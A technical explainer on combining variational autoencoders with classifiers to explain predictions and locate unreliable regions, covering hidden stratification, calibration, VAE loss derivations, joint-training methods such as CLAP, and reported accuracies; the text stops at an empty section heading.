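# Variational autoencoders for explaining classifiers and mapping where they are reliable

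## Classifiers, latent variables and variational autoencoders

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labeling an X-ray as showing a fracture or not. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. One encodes an input as a probability distribution over a few latent variables, and the other decodes those variables back into an input. Researchers combine classifiers with VAEs because the usual test of a classifier yields an average, which doesn't show where the errors are.

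A classifier that gets 96% of its test inputs right can be much less accurate on some kinds of input. For example, it could be 98% accurate on 95% of the inputs and 58% accurate on the other 5%, because 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.96. If that 5% is one recognisable kind of input, such as X-rays from an old scanner, then a clinic that still uses the old scanner has a classifier that is right only 58% of the time. Neither the overall accuracy nor the confidence attached to each prediction necessarily reveals this.

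In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients already under treatment, while the model did worse on the untreated patients whose lives were at risk. A radiologist discovered this by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain.

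A hip-fracture model in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The difference was statistically significant, but only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the lower figure reflects only about four missed fractures.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such gaps because it minimises the average loss over the training set. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes subclasses that are inherently hard from those that are rare and so contribute little to the average. Training can repair the gap due to rarity if someone supplies subclass labels, but they must first notice that the subclass exists.

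### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Test accuracy is the share of labelled inputs, held back from training, that the classifier gets right. It depends on both the classifier and the mix of inputs in the test set. If the share of hard cases doubles, accuracy falls even though the classifier is the same.

Confidence is a number that comes with each single prediction. The last layer of a classifying network produces one score $s_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

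$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_i$, and that value, here 0.67, is the confidence. Softmax outputs are always positive and sum to 1, as probabilities must, but predictions made with confidence 0.67 are not necessarily right two times in three.

When they are, the classifier is calibrated. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ test predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by the size of the bin:

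$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that most predictions of a well-trained model fall in the highest bins, so with this weighting the sparsely filled low-confidence bins hardly affect the result.

Guo and colleagues found the networks of 2017 overconfident, but that finding doesn't hold for neural networks in general, though it is still repeated as if it did. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found newer image classifiers underconfident on inputs like those they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094 on the ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fitted constant before the softmax, cut that ECE to 0.016. But on images at the worst level of corruption, the same kind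 of correction raised the ECE of another model, EVA, by 0.034. Calibration, like accuracy, therefore depends on both the classifier and the population of inputs.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give the wrong probability for individual inputs. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. Half of the group could be people who all have cancer, and the other half people of whom 20% do. The score would then match the group's average risk but not the risk in either half. This error is called the grouping loss, and there was previously no method of estimating it in standard settings. The paper derives a lower bound on it by dividing the inputs that share a score into regions and comparing outcomes between regions. The bound depends on how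 the regions are drawn, because it misses variation within them.

Drawing them directly in pixel space is impractical for images. A 28-by-28-pixel picture is a point in 784 dimensions, and shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels can move that point a long way. A VAE provides a space with fewer dimensions to work in.

### How a VAE works

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses but that the data doesn't record. Images of handwritten sevens differ in 784 pixel values, but much of the difference comes from slant, stroke thickness and a few other factors. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE as a way to learn such variables from unlabeled inputs.

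The first of the two networks, the encoder, takes an input $x$ and produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent variable. (In practice it outputs the logarithm of $\sigma$ or of $\sigma^2$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive.) The means and standard deviations define a Gaussian distribution over the latent space, written $q(z|x)$. So each input corresponds to a small cloud in that space, with a centre and a width along each axis.

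Next comes a random draw from the cloud:

$$z = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The latent point is calculated as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = -0.6$, this gives $z = 0.7$. Writing $z$ this way makes training practical. Training uses derivatives to adjust a network's weights, and drawing $z$ directly at random provides no derivative with respect to $\mu$ or $\sigma$. With the randomness in a separate variable $\varepsilon$, $z$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, with derivatives 1 and $\varepsilon$. Kingma and Welling call this the reparameterisation trick.

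The second network, the decoder, maps $z$ to a probability distribution $p(x|z)$ over inputs. For black-and-white pixels, it outputs the probability that each pixel is on; for continuous values, it outputs the mean of a Gaussian. The reconstruction loss is $-\log p(x|z)$, averaged over draws of $z$. With a Gaussian of fixed variance $\sigma_x^2$, this loss equals the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, divided by $2\sigma_x^2$, plus a constant.

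If reconstruction were the only goal, the encoder could shrink every cloud to a point and scatter the points far apart. The decoder would then have had no training on the space between them, and walking from one input to another through the latent space would produce rubbish. The KL term works against this. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the encoded distribution and a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every axis. For one latent variable it has a closed form:

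$$D_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the bracket is 1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386 = 1.636, and half of that is about 0.82 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Shifting the mean away from zero contributes 0.50 of this, and narrowing the cloud contributes 0.32. At $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ the penalty is zero, but every input encoded that way has the same cloud, so $z$ carries no information about $x$. With several latent variables, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each one.

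The VAE's loss is the sum of the reconstruction loss and the KL term, and the sum isn't arbitrary. What one would like to maximise is $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the real data. Computing it means averaging $p(x|z)$ over every possible $z$, and with a neural network as decoder there is no practical way to do that integral. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, get round the obstacle with an identity that holds for any choice of encoder:

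$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right)$$

The last term is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and $p(z|x)$, the exact distribution of latent points that could have produced $x$ under the current decoder. This term is intractable, but a KL divergence is never negative, so the part under the brace cannot exceed $\log p(x)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The negative ELBO is the reconstruction loss plus the KL term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. The last term in the identity is a different divergence. It equals the gap between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$, and it measures the encoder's error in approximating $p(z|x)$.

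Training is then routine. In the 2013 experiments, each step took a batch of 100 inputs, drew one noise value per latent variable for each input, computed the loss and updated both networks. Some of the models had only two latent variables, so the whole latent space could be printed as a grid of decoded digits that change gradually from one to the next.

The ELBO does not include a classifier or labels, so a VAE can lose features that a classifier relies on. Under squared error, a feature counts more the more pixels it changes and the more it changes them. Overall brightness affects every pixel, but a hairline fracture affects only a handful, so a VAE with few latent variables may drop the fracture even though it decides the diagnosis. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, gives physicists and microscopists a related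 warning that latent coordinates come out of the reconstruction task and are not automatically physical variables.

### The weight β and the class label

Many VAEs carry a weight β on the KL term, so that the loss becomes

$$\text{reconstruction loss} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. At β = 4, the encoding worked out above adds 3.27 to the loss instead of 0.82, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than 3.27. If every possible encoding on an axis would add more to the loss than it removes, the total loss is lowest when that axis stays at the prior for every input, which is called posterior collapse.

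Raising β is meant to encourage disentanglement, in the hope that each latent axis will represent one separate factor of variation, but it also makes reconstructions blurrier. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes the blur to information lost in a tighter latent bottleneck. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains this loss by splitting the average KL term into the mutual information between inputs and their codes, and the divergence between the prior and the distribution of codes pooled over all inputs. Only the second part pushes the axes towards independence, but β multiplies both, so raising it also penalises information the decoder needs. More recently, *L-VAE* (2025) again found that the reconstruction loss rises with β.

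Values of β from different papers are hard to compare. In Kalinin's form of the loss, β and the assumed pixel variance $\sigma_x^2$ appear only as a product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Coding conventions also change the effective β, but less visibly. Averaging the squared error over 784 pixels instead of summing it has the same effect as multiplying β by 784.

A conditional VAE gives the decoder a class label $y$ as well as the latent point, so that it models $p(x|z,y)$ and can generate inputs of a chosen class. Because the label supplies the class, the latent variables can represent everything else. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2014) demonstrated this on handwritten digits. Varying $z$ with the label fixed produced the same digit in different handwriting styles, upright on one side of the latent space and slanted on the other, while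 varying the label with $z$ fixed produced different digits in the same style. This is useful for work on classifiers because the decoder can generate varied examples of a class, such as sevens with different slants, each with its intended label.

### Two ways to attach a VAE to a classifier

In joint training, the VAE and the classifier share an encoder and train together, using a loss that adds a classification term to the two VAE terms. *Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification* (Bhushan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses joint training to flag predictions that lack support in the training data. The encoder compresses an image to 16 latent variables. The decoder reconstructs the image from these variables, and a single additional layer predicts the class from their means. The paper contrasts this system with MagNet, an earlier defence against manipulated inputs, which trains its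 autoencoder separately from the classifier.

A post hoc VAE is trained for an existing classifier, which stays unchanged. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. Its VAE learns to represent the data, and an extra term in the objective encourages a chosen subset of the latent factors to have a large influence on the classifier's output. In the paper's illustration, the inputs vary in colour and shape and the classifier responds to colour, so changing the colour factor changes the output but changing the shape factor does not. The method needs no labelled attributes, but it does need the gradient of each class probability with respect to the input. The classifier is therefore not strictly a black box, and someone with access only to its final answers could not use the method as it stands.

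The choice between joint training and the post hoc arrangement depends partly on which classifier one wants to explain. Joint training produces a new classifier whose prediction is a direct function of the latent point, so one can move the point and read off the new prediction without generating an image. But this classifier can use only the information that 16 or so numbers can carry, and an organisation that already has a classifier in service learns about that one only indirectly. The post hoc arrangement keeps the original classifier, but the latent point must first be decoded into an input for it. If the decoder blurs a texture the classifier relies on, the output may change because of the blur, and no explanation can include a factor that the VAE never learned.

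In either arrangement, a generative model has the advantage of changing inputs in ways that occur in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the number of late payments had been negative. Changing input features one at a time, without regard to which combinations occur, can produce such advice. A decoder that has learned the data well should seldom do so, but how well it has learned the data needs to be checked case by case.

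People use both arrangements to find which latent factors influence the prediction and where the prediction is reliable. A factor can have a large influence without causing errors. For example, the factor that turns a 1 into a 7 should change the prediction. A classifier can also be confidently wrong throughout a region of the latent space, where no small movement along any axis changes its output. Finding influential factors requires only the classifier's outputs, but finding unreliable regions also requires enough true labels in each region to estimate an error rate. In the pneumothorax study, checking the radiologist's labels for the presence of a drain against the diagnoses revealed the gap between 0.94 and 0.77. A latent factor that tracked the drain would have pointed to the same split, but labelled cases with and without drains would still have been needed to show in which group the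 model was failing.

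## Training a variational autoencoder and a classifier together

In a jointly trained model, the same few latent variables have to encode both the detail the decoder uses and the information that separates the classes. When the two conflict, a weight in the loss determines which takes priority.

### The joint loss, term by term

Bhushan and colleagues minimise a loss with four terms, averaged over the training set:

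$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right]}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{H\left(q(z|x),\,p(z)\right)}_{\text{cross-entropy to the prior}} - \underbrace{H\left(q(z|x)\right)}_{\text{entropy}} + \lambda_C\,\underbrace{\left[-\log c(y|z)\right]}_{\text{classification}}$$

Here $c(y|z)$ is the probability that the classifying layer assigns to the true class $y$, and $\lambda_C$ is the weight on the classification loss.

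The reconstruction term is the one from the ordinary VAE. The next two terms together are the KL term, since a KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy. Writing them separately shows two opposite pressures on the encoded cloud. For one latent variable and a standard Gaussian prior,

$$H(q,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2), \qquad H(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln\sigma$$

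The cross-entropy is smallest when the cloud shrinks to a point at the origin. The entropy grows as the cloud widens, and the loss subtracts it, so widening the cloud lowers this part of the loss. The two effects balance at $\sigma = 1$. For the cloud with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ from the previous section, the cross-entropy is 1.54 and the entropy is 0.73, and the difference is the 0.82 nats found there. Bhushan and colleagues also include the entropy term because it keeps the variance above zero, which should prevent badly scaled gradients.

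The classification term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1, and rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at a probability of 0.1.

The encoder and decoder consist of residual blocks, which are groups of convolutional layers that add their input back to their output. The encoder produces 16 means and 16 widths. One dense layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the 16 means plus a constant, and an activation function sets negative scores to zero. With ten classes, that layer has only 170 parameters. The encoder, whose output the decoder also uses, therefore does almost all the processing that separates the classes.

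Since this layer takes the means as input, the classification term does not depend on the widths. Some newer joint models instead give the classifier a random draw from the cloud, so the widths affect the classification loss. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025), a thesis, does this for recorded movements, and *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) does it for jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. Suppose two classes have their centres at −1 and +1 on one axis, with the boundary at 0. A draw lands on the wrong side 2.3% of the time at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 15.9% of the time at $\sigma = 1$. Training can reduce these errors by narrowing the clouds or by moving the classes apart.

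Other papers add terms to the basic loss. *TRISKELION-1* (2025), which encodes handwritten digits in 32 latent variables, adds a term that penalises latent variance. *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification* (2025) attaches a classifier to the latent variables of a VAE for skin images and trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real images from reconstructions. The VAE's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its reconstructions as real.

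### Why the classification weight is large

For example, if an image has a reconstruction loss of 80 and a KL term of 12, the VAE part of the loss is 92. The table compares an encoding that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 with one that gives it 0.5.

| | Probability 0.9 | Probability 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.588 |
| Total loss at $\lambda_C = 1$ | 92.11 | 92.69 | 0.59 |
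| Total loss at $\lambda_C = 50$ | 97.27 | 126.66 | 29.39 |

Suppose a change to the encoder lowers the true-class probability from 0.9 to 0.5 but sharpens the reconstruction. At $\lambda_C = 1$, the change reduces the total loss if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than 0.59, which is less than 1% of its value of 80. Rendering the background slightly better could be enough. At $\lambda_C = 50$, the reconstruction loss would have to fall by more than 29.39, over a third of its value.

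The classifying layer still learns when the classification term has a small weight, because its 170 parameters appear only in that term and training fits them to whatever latent space the encoder provides. But the label then has almost no effect on the encoder, so the result is close to a classifier fitted on top of an ordinary VAE.

The weight also affects how far the classes can move from the prior. Shifting the centre of a cloud from 0 to $\mu$ on one axis adds $\mu^2/2$ to the KL term. The gain of 0.59 at $\lambda_C = 1$ offsets the increase from a shift of about 1.1. The gain of 29.39 offsets the increase from a shift of 7.7, which is well outside the region where a standard Gaussian has nearly all its probability.

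Bhushan and colleagues chose $\lambda_C = 50$ empirically, a value they call large, and used it for all three of their data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs, which they grouped into eight types. They report no results at other values, so it's unclear how much their results depend on this choice. The effect of a given $\lambda_C$, like that of a given β, also depends on how the loss is coded. If the reconstruction loss is averaged over 784 pixels, the 80 in the example becomes 0.10, and even $\lambda_C = 1$ gives the label a dominant weight.

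*The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* instead puts its weight $\lambda$ on the VAE part of the loss. Dividing the loss by $\lambda$ gives the equivalent $\lambda_C = 1/\lambda$. The paper uses $\lambda = 1$ ($\lambda_C = 1$) for reconstructing images, $\lambda = 0.1$ ($\lambda_C = 10$) for most sets of computed features and $\lambda = 0.01$ ($\lambda_C = 100$) for one set. The physicists chose $\lambda$ for the best classification, without considering reconstruction quality. Kalinin tried a range of values for a similar weight in a model that predicts a number instead of a class.

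When the classification loss has enough weight, the classes form separate clusters in the latent space, because the loss rewards this separation. Bhushan and colleagues show such clusters for all three data sets, and *TRISKELION-1* presents its ten well-separated clusters of digits as confirmation that the latent space is interpretable. The clusters show that training worked, but they are weak evidence of interpretability because they would look much the same if no single axis meant anything to a person.

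### The origin in semi-supervised learning

Adding a classification loss to a VAE goes back to *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, by Kingma, Rezende and colleagues. They had a different aim, which was to use unlabelled inputs to help train a classifier when only a few inputs have labels.

Their simplest model, M1, isn't joint. It trains a VAE on all the images and afterwards trains a separate classifier on the latent variables of the labelled ones. The model called M2 is a conditional VAE with a class label $y$ and latent variables $z$. A classifier $q(y|x)$ supplies the label where it is missing. If $L(x,y)$ is the VAE loss for an image with a known label, the loss for an unlabelled image is

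$$U(x) = \sum_y q(y|x)\,L(x,y) - H\left(q(y|x)\right)$$

For each image, training computes the VAE loss for every possible label and weights each loss by the classifier's current probability for that label. As a result, the classifier learns to assign higher probability to labels that help the decoder model the image well.

But $q(y|x)$ doesn't occur in $L(x,y)$, so the labelled images would not train the classifier directly, and if every image had a label the classifier would get no training. Kingma and colleagues fixed this by adding $\alpha$ times the average of $-\log q(y|x)$ over the labelled images, with $\alpha = 0.1 \cdot N$ for $N$ data points. The other terms are sums over the data while this one is an average, so the weight on each labelled image depends on how many there are. If $N$ counts all 50,000 training images, each labelled image has a weight of 50 when 100 of them have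 labels and 0.1 when all of them do.

The added term resembles Bhushan and colleagues' fourth term, but the classifier takes a different input. In M2, the classifier's input is the image and $z$ represents only style, so the latent space can show how sevens differ from one another, but not directly why the classifier labeled an image a seven. Bhushan and colleagues' model computes the class score from the latent variables.

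The method was able to learn from few labels. With 100 labelled digits, M2 had an error of 11.97%, against 22.98% for a convolutional network. Kingma and colleagues then stacked the models, training M1 first and then M2 on M1's latent variables, and the error fell to 3.33%. With 3,000 labels, the error was 3.92% for M2 alone, 3.35% for the convolutional network and 2.18% for the stacked model. A drawback of the method is that the computation per training step grows in proportion to the number of classes, because the decoder must run once for each possible label.

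### Separating what the classifier uses from what it ignores

In Bhushan and colleagues' model, all 16 latent variables feed the classifying layer, so any of them may affect the prediction. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, divide the latent variables into two blocks, $z_1$ and $z_2$, before training. The classifier takes only $z_1$ as input, while the decoder takes both. Changing $z_2$ and decoding the result should produce images that differ in ways that don't affect the classifier's prediction.

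The loss is

$$\beta\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\right) + (1-\beta)\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,q(z|x)\right) + \alpha\left[-\log p(y|z_1)\right]$$

averaged over draws of $z$. This $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is not the weight of the β-VAE. Two encoders appear in the formula because the one that sees the label during training, $q(z|x,y)$, is of no use for a new image whose label nobody knows. The third term trains the encoder without the label, $q(z|x)$, to give the same answer.

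On MNIST, the model used ten variables for classification and five for everything else. Changing the five variables for a correctly classified 3 altered the width of the digit's upper and lower parts. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared these variants with the original and concluded that the point where the upper and lower strokes meet was what mattered for classifying the digit as a 3. This conclusion is based on a few images of one digit, but a person could check it.

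Dividing the latent space into blocks prevents $z_2$ from affecting the prediction there, because the classifier never reads it. But changing $z_2$ can still affect the prediction for the decoded image, because putting that image back through the encoder may give a different $z_1$. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested this by replacing $z_2$ with random values of increasing spread and counting how many test digits kept their predicted class. Their model did better than the semi-supervised VAE, but their most accurate version lost more labels at large spreads. For the explanations, they kept the spread below 2 and discarded any image whose class had changed, so one cannot tell from the images they show how often the decoder produces images that fail this check.

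### Why a plain joint model may not find the true factors

Reserving a block of variables for the classifier does not give each variable in that block its own meaning. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model called CLAP (concept learning and prediction) to address this problem.

The method assumes that a disease (the label) affects core factors, such as the shape of the heart and lungs, and that these combine with style factors, such as the make of the scanner, to produce the X-ray. An ideal explanation would use only the core factors, one per axis.

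A VAE with a classifier on its latent variables can predict as well as possible even if those variables don't match the true factors. Suppose the true factors are $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the best score is $3c_1 + c_2$. A model could instead learn the axes $a = c_1 + c_2$ and $b = c_1 - c_2$, for which $2a + b$ gives the same score. The decoder can undo the mixing, so the reconstructions can be just as good too, but moving along $a$ changes both factors at once. The latent space is also likely to have more variables than the data have factors, because nobody knows the right number. Style factors or duplicates may then end up in the classifier.

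CLAP adds a second encoder, which receives the label as well as the image, and a separate Gaussian prior for each class, under which the core latent variables are independent of one another. Both encoders feed the same decoder, so each latent variable has to mean the same thing in both. The training loss also penalises each latent variable the model uses, treating its decoder and classifier weights as one group. After training, predictions use only the encoder that takes just the image, with a linear classifier on its core variables, because the second encoder needs the label.

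Taeb and colleagues prove that this model recovers the core factors, apart from their order and scale, and predicts the label as well as is possible from the image. The proof requires unlimited data without noise, training that reaches the best possible value of the objective, a continuous one-to-one mapping from factors to images, and a simple classifier that can be optimal. The label must also change the variance of every core factor, each by a different ratio. This condition holds if a disease multiplies the variance of one factor by 4 and that of another by 9. If it multiplied both by 4, axes that mix the two factors could fit just as well. A disease that only shifts a factor by the same amount in every patient does not meet the condition, because the variance stays the same. A weaker version of the condition lets different labels affect different factors. The theorem does not establish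 whether real diseases behave like this, which is an empirical question.

The experiments used MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, three sets of object images with known factors. Taeb and colleagues made labels from rules about the factors. One MPI3D label, for example, meant that the object was a cone or a pyramid. CLAP classified more than 99% of the images correctly on each set, and its core axes matched the factors behind the labels, such as shape, size and colour. These factors take only a few values each and are not Gaussian, so the method worked somewhat beyond the conditions of its theorem. However, people judged the match by eye. They had also chosen the model's settings by looking at how the decoded training images changed along each axis, and they knew which factors they were hoping to see.

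Experiments on MPI3D that removed parts of the model confirmed the argument against the plain design. With only the predictive VAE, accuracy stayed high, but several factors changed together along one axis. Without the penalty on used variables, the model used some variables to draw the image and others to predict the label, so moving a variable that affects the prediction would barely change the picture. Other jointly trained models could fail in the same way, and nothing in Bhushan and colleagues' loss prevents it. CLAP also recovered the factors less well with one label per image than with several.

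On real chest X-rays with 14 disease labels each, CLAP learned separate axes that Taeb and colleagues interpret as heart shape and lung shape. In CCVAE, an earlier VAE that also trains on labels, these two shapes varied together. The true factors for these images are unknown, so the comparison relies on how the decoded X-rays look.

### A latent variable at the input of the softmax

Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen (2023), in *Variational Classification*, leave out the decoder and treat the numbers that enter the softmax layer of an ordinary classifier as the latent variable. Their starting point is that a softmax layer applies Bayes' rule under a hidden assumption. Suppose that within each class $y$ the latent points follow a Gaussian with centre $m_y$ and the same unit variance for all classes. Then the probability of class $y$ at the point $z$ is

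$$p(y|z) = \frac{e^{\,m_y \cdot z + b_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,m_k \cdot z + b_k}}, \qquad b_y = \log p(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_y\|^2$$

which is exactly a softmax of weighted sums. If the latent points really follow those Gaussians, the outputs are correct probabilities.

Ordinary training does not make the latent points in each class follow the Gaussian for that class. When each training image has one label, the classification loss is lowest if the encoder sends all the images of a class to a single point. A typical 7 and a doubtful one would then have the same latent position, so the classifier could not be less confident about the doubtful one. In practice the collapse is only partial. Dhuliawala and colleagues add a term that penalises the KL divergence between the actual distribution of latent points in each class and the Gaussian for that class. They can draw points from the actual distribution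 but have no formula for it, so they train small auxiliary classifiers to estimate the ratio between the two densities.

The method mainly improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the expected calibration error of a wide residual network fell from 0.111 to 0.048. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-50's error fell from 0.123 to 0.074 on the same measure. With only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 56.3%. The method was no better than an ordinary classifier at recognising out-of-distribution inputs.

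Without a decoder, however, this model can't turn a latent point back into an image, so it can't show what an axis represents. Norlander and Sopasakis (2019), in *Latent space conditioning for improved classification and anomaly detection*, kept the decoder and gave each class its own Gaussian prior, with no classification loss. In their two-dimensional latent space for MNIST, the 4s and the 9s overlapped completely. Lowering the reconstruction weight to 0.3, while keeping the KL weight at 1, separated them. So reconstructing the image still competes with separating the classes, even when the label enters through the prior.

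### Which classifier a joint model explains

A joint model's explanations apply to the new classifier and may be wrong about one already in use. Suppose a hospital has a pneumothorax classifier and trains a joint model on the same X-rays. The two could agree on nearly every image for different reasons. The old classifier might respond to chest drains, while the new one, which has only 16 latent variables, might encode the shape of the lung but not the drain. A latent axis that shows lung shape would then be misleading as an explanation of the old classifier, even though it accurately describes the new one.

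One could train the joint model to imitate the old classifier by using the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. It would be easy to measure how often the two agree on test images, but they could agree while responding to different features, particularly if those features usually occur together.

Taeb and colleagues see the restriction as a strength. When an explanation fitted to an existing classifier looks unreasonable, an expert cannot tell whether the classifier or the explanation is wrong. In CLAP, the explanation is part of the calculation. The score is a sum of latent values multiplied by weights, so values of 1.5 and 0.5 with weights of 2 and −1 contribute exactly 3 and −0.5. This is a good argument for someone free to choose a new classifier.

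Even for the new classifier, the explanation is exact only for the last step. The encoder that turns pixels into latent values is still a deep network, and Dhuliawala and colleagues say they treat theirs as a black box. A person learns what a latent variable means by looking at decoded images, and the re-encoding test by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez checks whether the encoder encodes those images as intended.

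### The cost in accuracy

A joint model could be less accurate than an ordinary classifier because its latent space may be too small to hold everything useful for the prediction, and the reconstruction and KL terms may use up some of that space. When there are few labels, these terms could also improve accuracy by giving the encoder something else to learn from. Training the same encoder with and without the VAE terms would measure their effect. The table gives the reported test accuracies and what each paper compared them with.

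| Model | Data | Accuracy (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhushan and colleagues | MNIST; Fashion-MNIST; traffic signs | 98.83; 92.26; 97.71 | No separately trained classifier |
| Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, best setting | MNIST; SVHN (house numbers); CIFAR-10 | 98.23; 90.78; 73.58 | Semi-supervised VAE: 97.35; 84.42; 63.07 |
| Taeb and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 90.3 | CCVAE: 89.8 |
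| Dhuliawala and colleagues, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100; Tiny-ImageNet | 93.2; 73.4; 59.3 | Same encoder, ordinary training: 93.7; 73.2; 59.7 |

Only Dhuliawala and colleagues compare their model with the same encoder trained in the ordinary way. The differences range from −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points, so shaping the latent space into Gaussians reduces performance little or not at all. But their model has no decoder, so the result does not show how reconstruction affects performance.

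Bhushan and colleagues compare rules for trusting a prediction, all applied to the same joint model, so their comparison doesn't bear on this. The X-ray figures are also hard to interpret because each of the 14 diseases is absent from most images, so a program that always answered "absent" would score well too.

Varying $\beta$ in Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's model gives the closest thing to a measurement of how much reconstruction lowers accuracy. The reconstruction term has little weight at $\beta = 0.01$ and nearly its full weight at $\beta = 0.9$. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.9 reduced accuracy from 73.58% to 71.45% at one setting of $\alpha$ and from 72.99% to 72.24% at double that setting. On the house numbers, the changes were −0.39 and +0.04 points. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 1.24 points when $\alpha$ was 60 and rose by 0.11 when it was 6,000. These results suggest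 that reconstruction lowers accuracy modestly, that the drop is larger on harder images, and that a heavier classification weight can reduce it. However, the figures are averages of five runs without a stated spread, and even at $\beta = 0.01$ the model is not a classifier trained alone.

The joint model reached 73.58% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 on the same photographs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez did not tune their networks for accuracy, and most of the 20-point gap may come from the weaker encoder, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost through joint training. A fair test would compare three classifiers with the same encoder: one without the narrow latent space, one with it but without the VAE terms, and the full joint model. Each would need several runs, because chance alone can produce a difference of 0.3 points between two equally good models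 on a test set of 10,000 digits with about 99% accuracy.

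## What axes, distances and gaps in the latent space mean

After training a VAE, people usually plot where it encodes each test input and colour the points by class. The plot is only partly reliable as a map in which clusters represent kinds of input and empty areas represent inputs that don't occur. It helps to know which parts of that reading are wrong before adding the classifier's accuracy to the plot.

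Kalinin describes four features that recur in the latent spaces of VAEs trained on microscope images and other scientific data. Inputs of the same kind occupy a region, called a domain. A narrow wall separates two domains, and the decoder's output changes from one kind to the other within it. Rare kinds of input may form small islands. When the KL term has too much weight, the domains merge, resulting in posterior collapse. All four features also occur in a simplified VAE whose smallest case can be solved almost entirely by hand.

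### Two classes on one axis

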